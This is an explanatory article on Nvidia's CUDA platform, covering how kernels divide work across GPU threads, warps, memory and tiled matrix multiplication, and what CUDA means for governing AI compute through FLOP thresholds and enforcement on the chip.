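# CUDA: How It Programs AI Chips and What Control of It Means for Governing AI Compute

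## What is CUDA, and why does it come up in debates about governing AI?

CUDA (Compute Unified Device Architecture) is the American chip company Nvidia's platform for running general programs on its graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes for video games. AI developers now use them to train and run much of the world's AI, and on Nvidia's chips they do so through CUDA. Stapleton (2026), in *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack*, estimates that nearly all GPU computing goes through CUDA, and notes that its compiler, driver library and mathematics libraries are all proprietary.

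CUDA comes up in policy debates as well as technical ones. Governments have begun to write rules about who may buy AI chips and how much computation a developer may use before extra duties apply. Some researchers want the chips themselves to help enforce such rules. Whether chips could do that depends partly on the software that runs them.

### CPUs, GPUs and matrix multiplication

The main processor of an ordinary computer is its central processing unit, or CPU. A CPU works through a sequence of instructions, which programmers call a thread, as fast as it can. In most programs each step depends on earlier ones, so CPU designers use many of the chip's transistors to keep that sequence moving. Some of these transistors form caches, which are small, fast memories for data the program is likely to need soon. Others handle flow control, which determines which instruction comes next.

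GPU designers put more of their transistors into arithmetic than CPU designers do. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to CUDA programming, a CPU can run a few tens of threads in parallel and a GPU can run thousands. Each thread runs more slowly on the GPU, but for a similar price and power use, the GPU executes far more instructions per second and moves more data to and from memory. TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) lists Nvidia's current Rubin GPU at 28,672 "CUDA cores", the company's name for its basic arithmetic units, spread over 224 larger processing units. Each of those larger units therefore has 128 cores, as many as the entire first CUDA chip had in 2006.

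All this arithmetic is useful only if the work splits into many pieces that do not have to wait for one another. Neural networks split very well. A layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight that the network has learned, and adds up the products, and it does this once for every number it puts out. For a whole batch of inputs the calculation becomes a matrix multiplication, C = AB, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the result is

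c<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>i1</sub>b<sub>1j</sub> + a<sub>i2</sub>b<sub>2j</sub> + … + a<sub>in</sub>b<sub>nj</sub>.

No entry of the product matrix C depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units could in principle compute them all at once. Multiplying two matrices that each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns gives a result with about 16.8 million entries, each of which takes 4,096 multiplications and nearly as many additions. A CPU can do the same calculations, but it has far fewer arithmetic units than a GPU.

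Engineers measure this kind of work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Multiplying the two matrices above takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, FLOP. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and writers on AI policy sometimes confuse the two units because their abbreviations are nearly the same.

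### Host, device and kernel

A GPU works alongside a CPU. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* calls the CPU and its memory the host, and the GPU and its memory the device. A CUDA program always starts on the host. NVIDIA's *CUDA Refresher* describes the basic routine, in which the program copies its input from host memory to device memory, runs a function on the GPU, and copies the results back.

That function is called a GPU kernel, which is different from the kernel of an operating system. Starting it is called a kernel launch. One launch starts many threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different pieces of the data. To add two large matrices, for example, a programmer writes the instructions for adding one pair of numbers and launches a thread for every pair. The host can do other work in the meantime.

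This division of labour matters to anyone who wants to monitor or limit a GPU, because the work has to pass through a point outside the GPU's arithmetic units. The GPU does not start an application by itself. Software on the host has to load the code, set aside the memory and request the launch.

### From disguised graphics to AlexNet

The earliest GPUs could carry out only a fixed set of drawing operations. By 2003 programmers could run their own code at some stages of the drawing process, and scientists noticed how much arithmetic the chips could do, but they had no direct way to use it. Peddie (2026) recounts in *8800 GTX laid AI computing foundation* that they had to express their calculations as graphics, storing the numbers as textures (the images that a game wraps around its objects) and writing the mathematics as operations on pixels. Research projects such as Brook showed that this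 could work, but anyone who wanted to simulate a molecule this way first had to learn the programming languages of computer graphics.

Nvidia announced CUDA on 8 November 2006, the day it launched the GeForce 8800 GTX, a $599 gaming card. It promised a C compiler for the GPU, which it called the industry's first, and speeds up to 100 times those of traditional approaches (NVIDIA, 2006). Two hardware changes made ordinary C practical. Threads could now write to any location in memory and pass data to each other through a small, fast memory on the chip. Nvidia released a test version of the software in February 2007 and version 1.0 in June.

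In Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20*, Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice-president who led the work, attributes CUDA's success to the decision to adapt C rather than invent a new language. Scientists and engineers already knew C, and Nvidia changed as little of it as possible. The company's leaders also wanted CUDA in every GPU they sold, including those for gamers who would never use it. Buck says this cost billions and that Nvidia made no money from it for ten years.

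CUDA let a university laboratory buy a parallel computer for the price of a gaming card. In 2009, Andrew Ng's group at Stanford reported large speed-ups for neural networks on GPUs. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used CUDA to train an image-recognition network called AlexNet on two GeForce GTX 580 cards. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet competition, and Peddie dates the modern era of deep learning from that win. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the frameworks researchers later used to write most of their networks, were developed on top of CUDA.

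Peddie points out that nobody in 2006 could have forecast the AI boom, since a commercial AI industry did not exist, and that Nvidia did not add circuits specifically for AI to its GPUs until 2017. Some AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, come from a separate line of design.

Nvidia marked CUDA's twentieth anniversary in November 2026. Peddie (2026), in *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers*, reports Nvidia's own counts of more than 11 million developers and more than 1,000 libraries. The developer count looks unreliable. Earlier that year, the company honoured 6 million developers at its GTC conference (NVIDIA, *20 Years of CUDA*), and a set of its slides gives 7 million (NVIDIA, 2026). The number of CUDA programmers may have nearly doubled within months, but it seems more likely that Nvidia changed whom it counts. A count of developers also does not measure how many of them would find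 it hard to leave CUDA.

### What people mean by "CUDA"

CUDA has several meanings, and people switch between them without noticing. Modal's glossary entry *What is the CUDA Software Platform?* lists three: a chip design, a parallel programming model, and a software platform. In 2006 Nvidia used the name mainly for the chip design. Arguments about who depends on CUDA are nearly always about software, and it helps to divide that meaning further.

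| Meaning of "CUDA" | What it consists of | What a developer needs in order to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming model | The scheme in which a host launches kernels and many threads share out the data; it belongs to no particular language | Another scheme for parallel work, which may be quite similar |
| Language extension and compiler | Additions to C++ and other languages, and the tools that turn the result into code for the GPU | A translation or a rewrite of the source code |
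| Libraries | Ready-made, tuned routines, such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and cuDNN for neural networks | Other routines that are as fast and as reliable |
| Nvidia's whole software platform | All of the above, together with the driver that operates the GPU | In practice, usually another company's chips |

People can depend on the CUDA platform without writing CUDA code. A researcher who trains a model in PyTorch may never have written a kernel, but the framework calls Nvidia's libraries at almost every step. An engineer who writes kernels in Triton, a language from OpenAI, no longer uses Nvidia's version of C++, but on an Nvidia GPU the finished code still runs on Nvidia's platform. A headline saying that a company has "moved off CUDA" could therefore mean either a quick change of programming language or a large-scale move to different chips.

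The distinction matters just as much for enforcement. Nvidia's *The CUDA platform* explains that the CUDA Toolkit, which contains the libraries and programming tools, is a separate product from the driver. It compares the driver to an operating system for the GPU, needed for every use of the chip, including graphics. If a government told Nvidia to build a restriction into a matrix library, a developer could avoid it by writing a different matrix routine. The same restriction in the driver would affect every program on the machine, whatever language it was written in, as long as the machine kept running that driver. A proposal to put a rule in CUDA therefore needs to specify which part of CUDA would contain it.

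### Why chips, and what would carry out a rule about them

Compute governance means steering AI development through control or knowledge of the chips it needs. "Compute" here is the computing power that goes into an AI system. The usual case for compute governance, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adopts from earlier work, is that compute differs from data, algorithms and finished models in three ways. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a lot of physical equipment and power. It is excludable, because governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers through export controls and licences. It is also quantifiable, because regulators can express the size of a training run in FLOP and use the number as a rough stand-in for what the resulting model can do. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone who has a copy can make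 another.

The European Union's AI Act already works this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and it places additional duties on the developer, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. That threshold equals about 73 trillion matrix multiplications of the size described above. A single chip sustaining 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would need more than 300 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days, but that many chips, with their cooling and power supply, are difficult to hide.

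FLOP are an imperfect measure of danger. The European threshold does not rise automatically, while the compute behind the most advanced models has doubled roughly every six months, according to Ansari, so a threshold that once covered a few exceptional systems gradually covers many more. Better algorithms also let developers achieve the same ability with less computation.

A more practical weakness is that regulators have mostly had to rely on developers to report their own compute use. Ansari found no independent technical means of checking how much compute a developer had used in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom. President Biden's administration introduced American reporting rules in 2023, but an order revoked them in January 2025, before they had faced a serious test. American export controls on AI chips, in force since October 2022, have a similar weakness because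 they depend on knowing where a chip has gone after its sale and who is using it, but provide no way of finding out.

Rules about AI chips need a means of enforcement. Sometimes a customs officer can enforce them, or a cloud company can do so by checking its billing records, without access to the workings of the chip. But several proposals would require the chip itself to count its operations, verify its location, check for a valid licence or shut down on command. Those functions need a mechanism on the machine, and much of what runs a chip is software, from the libraries that a program calls to the driver on the host and the firmware inside the GPU. Nvidia writes most of these layers for its own hardware. Developers can replace some of them or switch to another supplier, and AI systems that write code may be making both easier. This raises the questions of how hard it still is for users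 to leave CUDA, whether a determined owner could remove a control that relies on its software, and who would have the power to activate that control.

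## How does a CUDA program divide work among thousands of threads?

All the threads in a kernel launch run the same code, so each thread uses its position among the others to calculate which piece of the data to work on.

The usual teaching example adds two lists of numbers, which programmers call vectors. This version follows the one in NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++*, with shorter names:

```
__global__ void add(float* a, float* b, float* c, int n)
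{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n)
        c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}
```

To add two vectors of 1,000,000 numbers, the host runs these lines:

```
int n = 1000000;
int perBlock = 256;
int blocks = (n + perBlock - 1) / perBlock;
add<<<blocks, perBlock>>>(a, b, c, n);
```

### The addition kernel, line by line

The word `__global__` marks the function as a kernel, so the compiler turns it into code for the GPU and lets the host launch it. The parameters `a`, `b` and `c` are the addresses of three arrays that the GPU can access, and `n` is the length of each array. `void` means the function returns no value. A kernel can deliver its results only by writing them to memory, as this one does with `c`.

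The next line gives each thread its index. A launch groups the threads into blocks of equal size, in this case 256. Inside the kernel, `blockIdx.x` is the number of the thread's block, `blockDim.x` is the size of a block, and `threadIdx.x` is the thread's place within its block. Numbering starts from zero. The index is therefore

i = blockIdx.x × blockDim.x + threadIdx.x.

Thread 37 of block 1,000 has the index 1,000 × 256 + 37 = 256,037, and it adds the two numbers at that position. Each thread has a unique index, and the indices have no gaps. The ".x" is there because blocks and grids can have up to three dimensions, which is convenient for images and matrices but doesn't affect speed.

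In the host code, the triple angle brackets contain the number of blocks and the number of threads in each. One million divided by 256 is 3,906.25, so 3,906 blocks would be too few. Integer division in C++ drops the remainder, so the code adds 255 before dividing to round up. The launch starts 3,907 blocks, or 1,000,192 threads, which is 192 more than there are numbers to add.

All the surplus threads are in the last block, which starts at index 999,936. Its first 64 threads add the last 64 pairs of numbers. The other 192 have indices of 1,000,000 or more, past the ends of the vectors, so the test `if (i < n)` makes them do nothing. Without the test, they would read and write outside the arrays, which could crash the program or silently overwrite other data. According to NVIDIA, a few idle threads in a working block add little overhead, but programmers should avoid launching blocks in which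 every thread is idle.

NVIDIA calls a block size of 256 threads arbitrary but often a good starting value, and the maximum is 1,024. A multiple of 32 helps because the hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. Each block here has 8 warps, and the whole launch has 31,256.

This code has barely changed over CUDA's history. NVIDIA's *CUDA Tutorial* (2008) contains the same kernel and index formula, but without the test for surplus threads.

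### What each level guarantees

The larger processing units in Nvidia's GPUs, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each have their own schedulers and fast memory. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports that the B200, an AI chip from the Blackwell generation that preceded Rubin, has 148 SMs in eight groups. The levels of the thread hierarchy roughly match this layout.

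| Level | Size | Where it runs | What the programmer can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | 32 threads | One SM | The threads execute together, one common instruction at a time |
| Block | Up to 1,024 threads | One SM | The threads can share fast memory and wait for one another |
| Cluster (optional, since the Hopper generation) | Up to 8 blocks, or more on some chips | One group of neighbouring SMs | The blocks run at the same time and can read each other's shared memory |
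| Grid | All the blocks of one launch | The whole GPU | Every block runs, in no particular order |

Threads in the addition kernel work independently, but in many other kernels they depend on one another's results. Suppose a block has to add up 256 numbers. Each thread first copies one number into shared memory, a small, fast memory on the SM, and then one thread adds them all. If that thread starts before the other warps have finished copying, it will read slots that have not yet been filled. The programmer prevents this with a barrier, `__syncthreads()`, which no thread in the block can pass until all of them have reached it.

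CUDA has no ordinary barrier of this kind between blocks, because a grid can contain far more blocks than the GPU can hold at once. Each SM in a B200 has room for 2,048 threads, or eight blocks of 256, so the chip can hold 1,184 of the 3,907 blocks in the example at once. If those 1,184 blocks all waited for a result from the last block, none of them would finish, and the last block would never start. The programming model therefore requires, with a few exceptions, that a kernel give correct results whatever order its blocks run in, including one at a time.

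Blocks can still contribute to a common result. Each can add its subtotal to a number in the GPU's main memory, using an "atomic" operation that keeps simultaneous additions from interfering with each other. Computers round floating-point sums at each step, so if the blocks add their subtotals in a different order, the last digits of the total can change from one run to the next. A program can also end the kernel and launch another to combine the subtotals. A software tool called cooperative groups lets an entire grid synchronise, but only if all its blocks fit on the GPU at once.

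In return for these restrictions, the same program can run on chips of very different sizes. A GPU with a single SM of the same kind would work through the 3,907 blocks eight at a time, in 489 rounds. The B200 needs between three and four. In practice, the scheduler puts a new block on an SM as soon as there is room, without waiting for a round to end. The programmer does not have to know how many SMs the chip has, and a later chip with more of them can run more blocks at once without changes to the source code. More SMs help only if the grid has enough blocks to use them. A kernel with 100 blocks would leave at least 48 of the B200's SMs idle.

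Clusters, which Nvidia introduced with its Hopper chips in 2022, slightly relax the independence of blocks. All the blocks in a cluster run at the same time within one group of SMs, so they can safely wait for one another. Nvidia's *Writing SIMT Kernels* gives the example of a histogram, which counts how many values fall into each of many bins. When the bins no longer fit into one SM's shared memory, a cluster can spread them over several SMs instead of using the much slower main memory. According to Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, Blackwell chips can also pair neighbouring blocks to share matrix data, which avoids moving it twice. A kernel that depends on clusters does not run on chips older than Hopper, and the GPU must have room for all the blocks of a cluster at once.

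### How a warp executes

An SM divides each block into warps of 32 consecutive threads, so threads 0 to 31 form one warp and threads 32 to 63 the next. It issues each instruction once for the whole warp, and each thread carries it out on its own data. Nvidia calls this SIMT, for "single instruction, multiple threads". CPUs have a similar technique called SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), in which software must pack the data into groups of a fixed width. With SIMT, a CUDA programmer writes code for one thread, and the hardware groups the threads into warps.

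This arrangement saves circuitry, because the SM fetches and decodes each instruction once for 32 threads. It also helps the SM cope with slow memory. A number from the GPU's main memory takes hundreds of clock cycles to arrive, so when one warp has to wait, the SM runs another. CPU designers try to shorten such waits with large caches, and they fill the time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting on them early. NVIDIA's *Advanced Kernel Programming* explains that an SM issues each thread's instructions in order, without such prediction.

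In the addition kernel, each warp requests its values from `a` and then from `b`. *Basic question about hiding latency*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, explains that a warp stalls only when it reaches an instruction that needs a value that hasn't arrived, which here is the addition. A scheduler on the SM then issues instructions from other warps that are ready. Switching between warps takes no time because every warp's values stay in registers, the fastest storage on the chip, from the warp's start to its finish. A CPU's operating system, by contrast, has to save one thread's working values and load another's before switching.

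The Hopper SM has four warp schedulers, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming and Optimization* (2024). Its 2,048 threads make 64 warps, so each scheduler has up to 16 to choose from. In a simplified example, suppose each warp can issue 25 instructions, one per cycle, before it has to wait 375 cycles for data. A single warp would keep its scheduler busy for 25 of every 400 cycles, while 16 warps taking turns would fill all 400. Real kernels are less regular, and the schedulers may have nothing to run at the start of a launch, when every warp is waiting for its first data.

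Threads in a warp share each instruction, so when they take different branches, which programmers call divergence, the warp runs the branches one after another. Suppose a kernel does one calculation for even indices and another for odd ones, and each takes 100 cycles. The warp runs both, switching off the threads that don't belong to the current branch, so it takes 200 cycles even though each thread needs only 100 cycles of work. If all 32 threads took separate paths of equal length, the warp would run at 1/32 of its full speed.

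Divergence arises only within a warp. If the kernel instead gave one calculation to the first 32 indices, the other to the next 32, and so on, each warp would take a single branch and lose no time. The test `if (i < n)` in the addition kernel is harmless for the same reason. One million is an exact multiple of 32, so in the last block two warps use all their threads and the other six exit immediately. With 1,000,001 numbers, one warp would have a single active thread and 31 idle ones, a trivial loss in a launch of this size. Matrix multiplication has hardly any branches that depend on the data, which is one reason neural networks suit GPUs so well.

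Before Nvidia's Volta chips of 2017, all 32 threads of a warp shared one program counter, which tracks the next instruction to run. If one thread waited for another on a different branch, the warp could hang forever. Since Volta, each thread has had its own program counter, and the hardware groups together threads of a warp that are at the same point in the program. The change broke some older code that assumed the threads would run in step, and Nvidia now tells programmers to request synchronization explicitly.

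Matrix arithmetic has moved further from the original scheme. On earlier chips, the threads of a warp had to act together to start a multiplication on the tensor cores, the SM's matrix units. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran describe how a single thread can do this on Blackwell, which frees the others for tasks such as preparing the next data. The most important operation in AI is therefore no longer divided among a warp's 32 threads.

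### Occupancy

If waiting warps need others to cover for them, it seems best to have as many warps on each SM as possible. Programmers measure this with occupancy, the number of active warps on an SM divided by the most it can hold. Several resources can run out before the SM is full, and registers are often the first. A B200 SM has 65,536 of them, each holding 32 bits. If every thread needs 32 registers, all 2,048 threads fit. If every thread needs 64, the SM has registers for only

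65,536 / 64 = 1,024 threads,

or 32 warps out of a possible 64, and occupancy is 50 per cent.

Block size also matters, because an SM accepts only whole blocks. The table applies NVIDIA's limits for this SM and assumes that each thread needs at most 32 registers unless stated otherwise.

| Kernel | What limits it | Threads on the SM | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 threads per block | The thread limit, reached exactly | 2,048 | 100% |
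| 256 threads per block, 64 registers per thread | Registers | 1,024 | 50% |
| 768 threads per block | A third block would exceed the thread limit | 1,536 | 75% |
| 32 threads per block | An SM holds at most 32 blocks | 1,024 | 50% |
| 256 threads per block, 100 KB of shared memory per block | Shared memory has room for two blocks | 512 | 25% |

A programmer can raise occupancy by telling the compiler to use fewer registers per thread. Values that no longer fit "spill" into the GPU's main memory, and the thread has to fetch them back when it needs them. NVIDIA notes that lowering register use may still be worthwhile. It may also slow the kernel, because spilling adds to the memory delays that the extra warps are meant to hide.

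Threads with plenty of registers can also hide delays by requesting several values at once and doing more independent work before they need any of them. If each warp in the earlier calculation ran 50 instructions before each wait of 375 cycles, eight warps per scheduler (half occupancy) would keep the scheduler busy for 400 of every 425 cycles. Doubling the number of warps could gain at most 6 per cent, and it would halve the registers available to each thread. Fast matrix kernels often run at low occupancy because they keep large pieces of the matrices close to the arithmetic units. Occupancy helps programmers find out why a kernel is slow, but they still have to measure which version is fastest.

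### Streams and graphs

An AI program launches many kernels, and the host has to keep the GPU supplied with them. Launches are asynchronous, so the host queues each request and continues without waiting for the kernel to start or finish. A program that needs the result must wait for it explicitly, for instance by calling `cudaDeviceSynchronize()`. An error, such as a kernel reading a forbidden address, may also surface only several calls later, at an unrelated line of host code.

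The queues are called streams. As NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Execution* explains, operations in one stream run in the order in which the program added them, while operations in different streams may overlap. If a program has ten batches of data, and each takes 2 milliseconds to copy to the GPU and 3 to process, the job takes 50 milliseconds in one stream. With several streams, the GPU can copy the next batch while it processes the current one, and the job takes 32 milliseconds. When work in one stream needs a result from another, the program puts a marker called an event into the stream producing the result and makes the other stream wait for it. A program can lose overlap by accident, because a launch that names no stream goes into a default stream, which by default waits for most other streams and makes them wait for it.

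Queues do not help if the host CPU cannot fill them fast enough. In deep learning, NVIDIA attributes 10 to 100 microseconds of each launch to moving between Python and C++, 5 to 20 to choosing a kernel and checking its inputs, 5 to 15 to the driver, and 1 to 5 to the transfer to the GPU. Most of the launch time can therefore be spent in the frameworks above CUDA. Many kernels finish in a few microseconds, so an expensive GPU may sit idle while a much cheaper CPU prepares its next task.

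CUDA graphs reduce this overhead. A graph is a list of operations and their dependencies, such as "run B and C after A, and D after both". The program defines the graph once, the CUDA software checks and prepares it, and the program can then launch the whole graph repeatedly, with a single request each time. NVIDIA's *CUDA Graphs* describes stream capture, a convenient way to make a graph in which CUDA records the operations a program sends to a stream instead of running them. PyTorch uses this method.

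NVIDIA's *CUDA Graph* reports that launching operations separately takes 20 to 200 microseconds each, while launching an entire graph takes about 10, depending on its size. If a model runs 500 kernels of 10 microseconds each at every step, the GPU has 5 milliseconds of work per step. Even at 20 microseconds per launch, the CPU needs 10 milliseconds to launch those kernels separately, so the GPU is idle half the time. A graph removes nearly all of that idle time. Recording one takes roughly 100 milliseconds, but the time saved makes up for this after about 20 steps. Graphs suit work that repeats exactly, because the data's shapes and memory addresses have to stay the same. A program whose inputs keep changing size may need several graphs or have to run partly without them.

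Graphs also mean that a monitor counting only launch requests on the host would miss much of the GPU's work. The driver handles each operation when it prepares the graph, but afterwards a single request may launch hundreds of kernels. Kernels can even launch prepared graphs from the GPU, without involving the CPU.

### More than one GPU

CUDA automatically spreads a kernel's blocks over the SMs of one GPU, but not over several GPUs. NVIDIA's *Programming Systems with Multiple GPUs* explains that memory allocations and kernel launches go to whichever device the host program last selected. To add the two vectors on four GPUs, the programmer would have to cut both vectors into quarters, copy each matching pair of quarters to a different GPU and launch a kernel of 977 blocks on each GPU. Launches are asynchronous, so all four kernels can run at once.

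GPUs can process separate quarters of a vector without exchanging results, but in AI training they have to exchange results constantly. In a common arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. It calculates how the model's weights should change, and the GPUs then have to average these changes before the next step. CUDA lets one GPU copy data directly from another, and in suitable systems a kernel can read another GPU's memory as it runs, for example over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between its chips. CUDA itself has no ready-made operation for averaging across a group of GPUs. Developers get that from separate Nvidia libraries, chiefly NCCL, usually through a framework such as PyTorch.

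### What the programmer sees and what stays hidden

Programmers choose the size of the grid and its blocks, which thread handles which data, and where to use barriers and streams. The hardware decides which SM runs each block, in what order the blocks start, and which warp runs next. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the programming model does not reflect warps, although they affect performance. A programmer can write a correct kernel without knowing about warps, but probably needs to understand them to make it fast.

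Because CUDA divides work into independent blocks, a correct kernel does not depend on the number of SMs or the order in which the blocks run, so it should still give correct results on a new Nvidia chip. Its speed, however, may depend on a block size and number of registers chosen for the old chip. Engineers who want the full performance of a new generation have to retune their most important kernels, and for Hopper and Blackwell they have also had to adopt clusters and new matrix instructions.

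The launch request in the example specifies that 1,000,192 threads will run, but not what they will do. Each thread here performs at most one addition, while another kernel launched with the same two numbers in the angle brackets could loop through a million multiplications in every thread. To estimate the FLOP of an AI workload, an outside monitor would therefore have to examine the kernel's code and inputs, or read counters on the chip.

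## Why does memory decide the speed of a CUDA program, and what do tiles change?

A GPU can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. The addition kernel is an extreme case because it reads two 4-byte numbers and writes a third for each addition, moving 12 bytes to do a single FLOP. *TileBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured a main-memory bandwidth of 6,539 gigabytes per second on a B200. That is enough for about 545 billion of these additions per second, whereas the chip's ordinary arithmetic units could do roughly 37 trillion.

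More warps would not speed up such a kernel, because high occupancy hides the delay before data arrives but cannot raise the amount of data that memory delivers each second. A programmer can speed it up only by moving fewer bytes or doing more work with each one.

### Where a GPU keeps its data

The table combines sizes from NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* with rounded bandwidths from freeCodeCamp's *The Evolution of NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Memory Architecture*.

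| Memory | Which threads can use it | Size on a B200 | Bandwidth over the whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | A single thread | 256 KB per SM | The highest on the chip |
| Shared memory | One block, or the blocks of a cluster | Up to 228 KB per SM | About 40 TB/s |
| L2 cache | All threads | 126 MB | About 20 TB/s |
| Main memory | All threads | 180 GB | 8 TB/s nominal, 6.5 TB/s measured |

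Main memory, which Nvidia calls global memory, consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor. The hardware fills the L2 cache automatically with recently used data. Shared memory holds only what the program copies into it. Each SM has a 256 KB store divided between shared memory and a small automatic cache, and the program can choose the split.

The fast memories are small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 32-bit numbers takes up 67 MB, which is too big for the shared memory on a B200, about 34 MB in total. Two such matrices slightly exceed the L2 cache. A program that multiplies large matrices therefore has to bring them onto the SMs in pieces, and its speed depends heavily on how often it brings in the same piece.

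### Coalesced access

The pattern in which threads read memory also affects speed, because the GPU moves data in 32-byte segments. When a warp executes a load, the hardware gathers the requests of its 32 threads and fetches every segment they touch. If neighbouring threads read neighbouring 4-byte numbers, the warp needs 128 bytes, which fill exactly four segments. Programmers call this coalesced access, and the addition kernel achieves it because consecutive threads have consecutive indices.

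Now suppose that the 32 threads read down a column of the 4,096-wide matrix, which the program has stored row by row. Each number is 16,384 bytes from the next, so every thread touches a different segment. The GPU fetches 1,024 bytes to deliver 128 useful ones. A cache may keep some of the other bytes for later use, but otherwise the kernel wastes seven-eighths of the bandwidth it uses. NVIDIA lists coalescing among its high-priority recommendations for all CUDA chips.

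### The roofline

Engineers estimate whether memory or arithmetic limits a kernel with a number called arithmetic intensity, the FLOP a kernel performs divided by the bytes it moves to and from main memory. The highest speed it can reach is then

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth).

A graph of this formula rises in a straight line and then turns flat, so engineers call it the roofline. For 32-bit matrix multiplication on the B200, Cui and colleagues set the flat part at 1,100 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s). That is the speed of the tensor cores, which round 32-bit inputs to a less precise format called TF32 before multiplying them. With the measured bandwidth, the line turns flat at 1,100 / 6.539, or about 168 FLOP per byte. Below that intensity, the tensor cores spend part of their time waiting for data.

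The earlier example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, takes 137 billion FLOP. In the simplest kernel, each thread calculates one entry of the result. It reads a row of A and a column of B, which together hold 8,192 numbers, or 32,768 bytes. The 16.8 million threads together read about 550 GB, although the two matrices occupy only 0.13 GB. The intensity is therefore 0.25 FLOP per byte, and the roofline limits the kernel to 1.6 TFLOP/s, or 0.15 per cent of the peak.

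The remedy is to let the threads of a block share what they read. Each block calculates a square piece of the result, called a tile, with 128 rows and 128 columns:

1. The block sets 16,384 running totals to zero, one for each entry of its tile.
2. It copies a slice of A, 128 rows by 32 columns, and a slice of B, 32 rows by 128 columns, into shared memory.
3. Its threads wait at a barrier until both slices are complete.
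4. They multiply the slices and add the products to the running totals.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next slices, 128 times in all, and then write the totals to main memory.

The block now uses each fetched number 128 times instead of once. A block reads about 4.2 MB for each of the 1,024 tiles, or 4.3 GB in total. The intensity rises to 32 FLOP per byte. For 32-bit numbers and a tile *T* entries wide, the intensity is *T*/4.

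| Method | Data read | FLOP per byte | Roofline on a B200 | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each thread fetches its own inputs | 550 GB | 0.25 | 1.6 TFLOP/s | 84 ms |
| 128 × 128 tiles | 4.3 GB | 32 | 209 TFLOP/s | 0.66 ms |
| 256 × 256 tiles | 2.1 GB | 64 | 419 TFLOP/s | 0.33 ms |
| Each input read exactly once | 0.13 GB | 1,024 | 1,100 TFLOP/s | 0.12 ms |

These figures assume that every read goes to main memory. In practice the L2 cache supplies many of the repeated reads, so real kernels can beat the roofline values in the first three rows. Good kernels depend on this, because reaching 168 FLOP per byte by tile size alone would require a tile about 670 entries wide for each block, and the block's running totals would take up seven times the registers of an SM. *Introduction to CUDA Tile (2026)*, a set of Nvidia slides, describes a method that takes fewer resources. It renumbers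 the blocks so that those running at the same time work on neighbouring tiles. Neighbouring tiles need many of the same rows and columns, so one fetch from main memory can serve several blocks.

Cui and colleagues compared two kernels with different tile sizes on a similar multiplication, with an inner dimension of 20,480 instead of 4,096. The kernel with 128 × 128 tiles loaded 21.5 GB and the one with 256 × 256 tiles loaded 10.7 GB, as the formula predicts. The kernel with larger tiles ran 1.55 times as fast. Even the slower kernel kept the tensor cores active over half the time. Main memory alone could support only 19 per cent, so the L2 cache must have supplied much of the kernel's data.

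Larger tiles also have a drawback. The 4,096 × 4,096 result contains only 256 tiles of the larger size. If each of the B200's 148 SMs processes one tile at a time, 40 SMs are idle in the second round.

The balance between memory and arithmetic changes from chip to chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists a nominal bandwidth of 22 TB/s and a TF32 speed of 2,000 TFLOP/s for the newer Rubin chip. The roofline's turning point for 32-bit inputs is therefore 91 FLOP per byte, compared with 138 on the B200 at its nominal bandwidth. For 8-bit inputs, the turning point rises from about 560 on the B200 to 800 on Rubin. Memory is therefore less of a constraint on Rubin than on the B200 for 32-bit inputs, but more of one for 8-bit inputs.

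### Tensor cores and the hardware that feeds them

Without tensor cores, the 128 × 128 tile would be large enough to keep memory from limiting the program's speed. The ordinary arithmetic units of a B200 can do about 74 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic if each unit completes a multiplication and an addition in every cycle. At that speed the roofline turns flat at 11 FLOP per byte, well below the tile's 32. Tensor cores raised the arithmetic limit about fifteenfold, so memory again limits the speed with this tile.

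A tensor core multiplies two small matrices in one operation and adds the product to a running total. Nvidia introduced tensor cores with Volta and has since changed how programs use them. According to *Introduction to CUDA Tile*, eight threads cooperated on each operation on Volta, a whole warp on Ampere, and four warps on Hopper. On Blackwell, a single thread starts the operation. In the presentation's examples, a Volta operation multiplies an 8 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 8 one (512 FLOP), and a Hopper operation multiplies a 64 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 64 one (131,072 FLOP).

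Nvidia also changed how data reaches the SM. A thread can load a number into one of its registers and then write it to shared memory, but this uses registers and instructions. On Ampere chips, a thread can start a copy straight to shared memory and continue with other work while it runs. Hopper added the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), a unit that copies an entire tile after one thread describes it.

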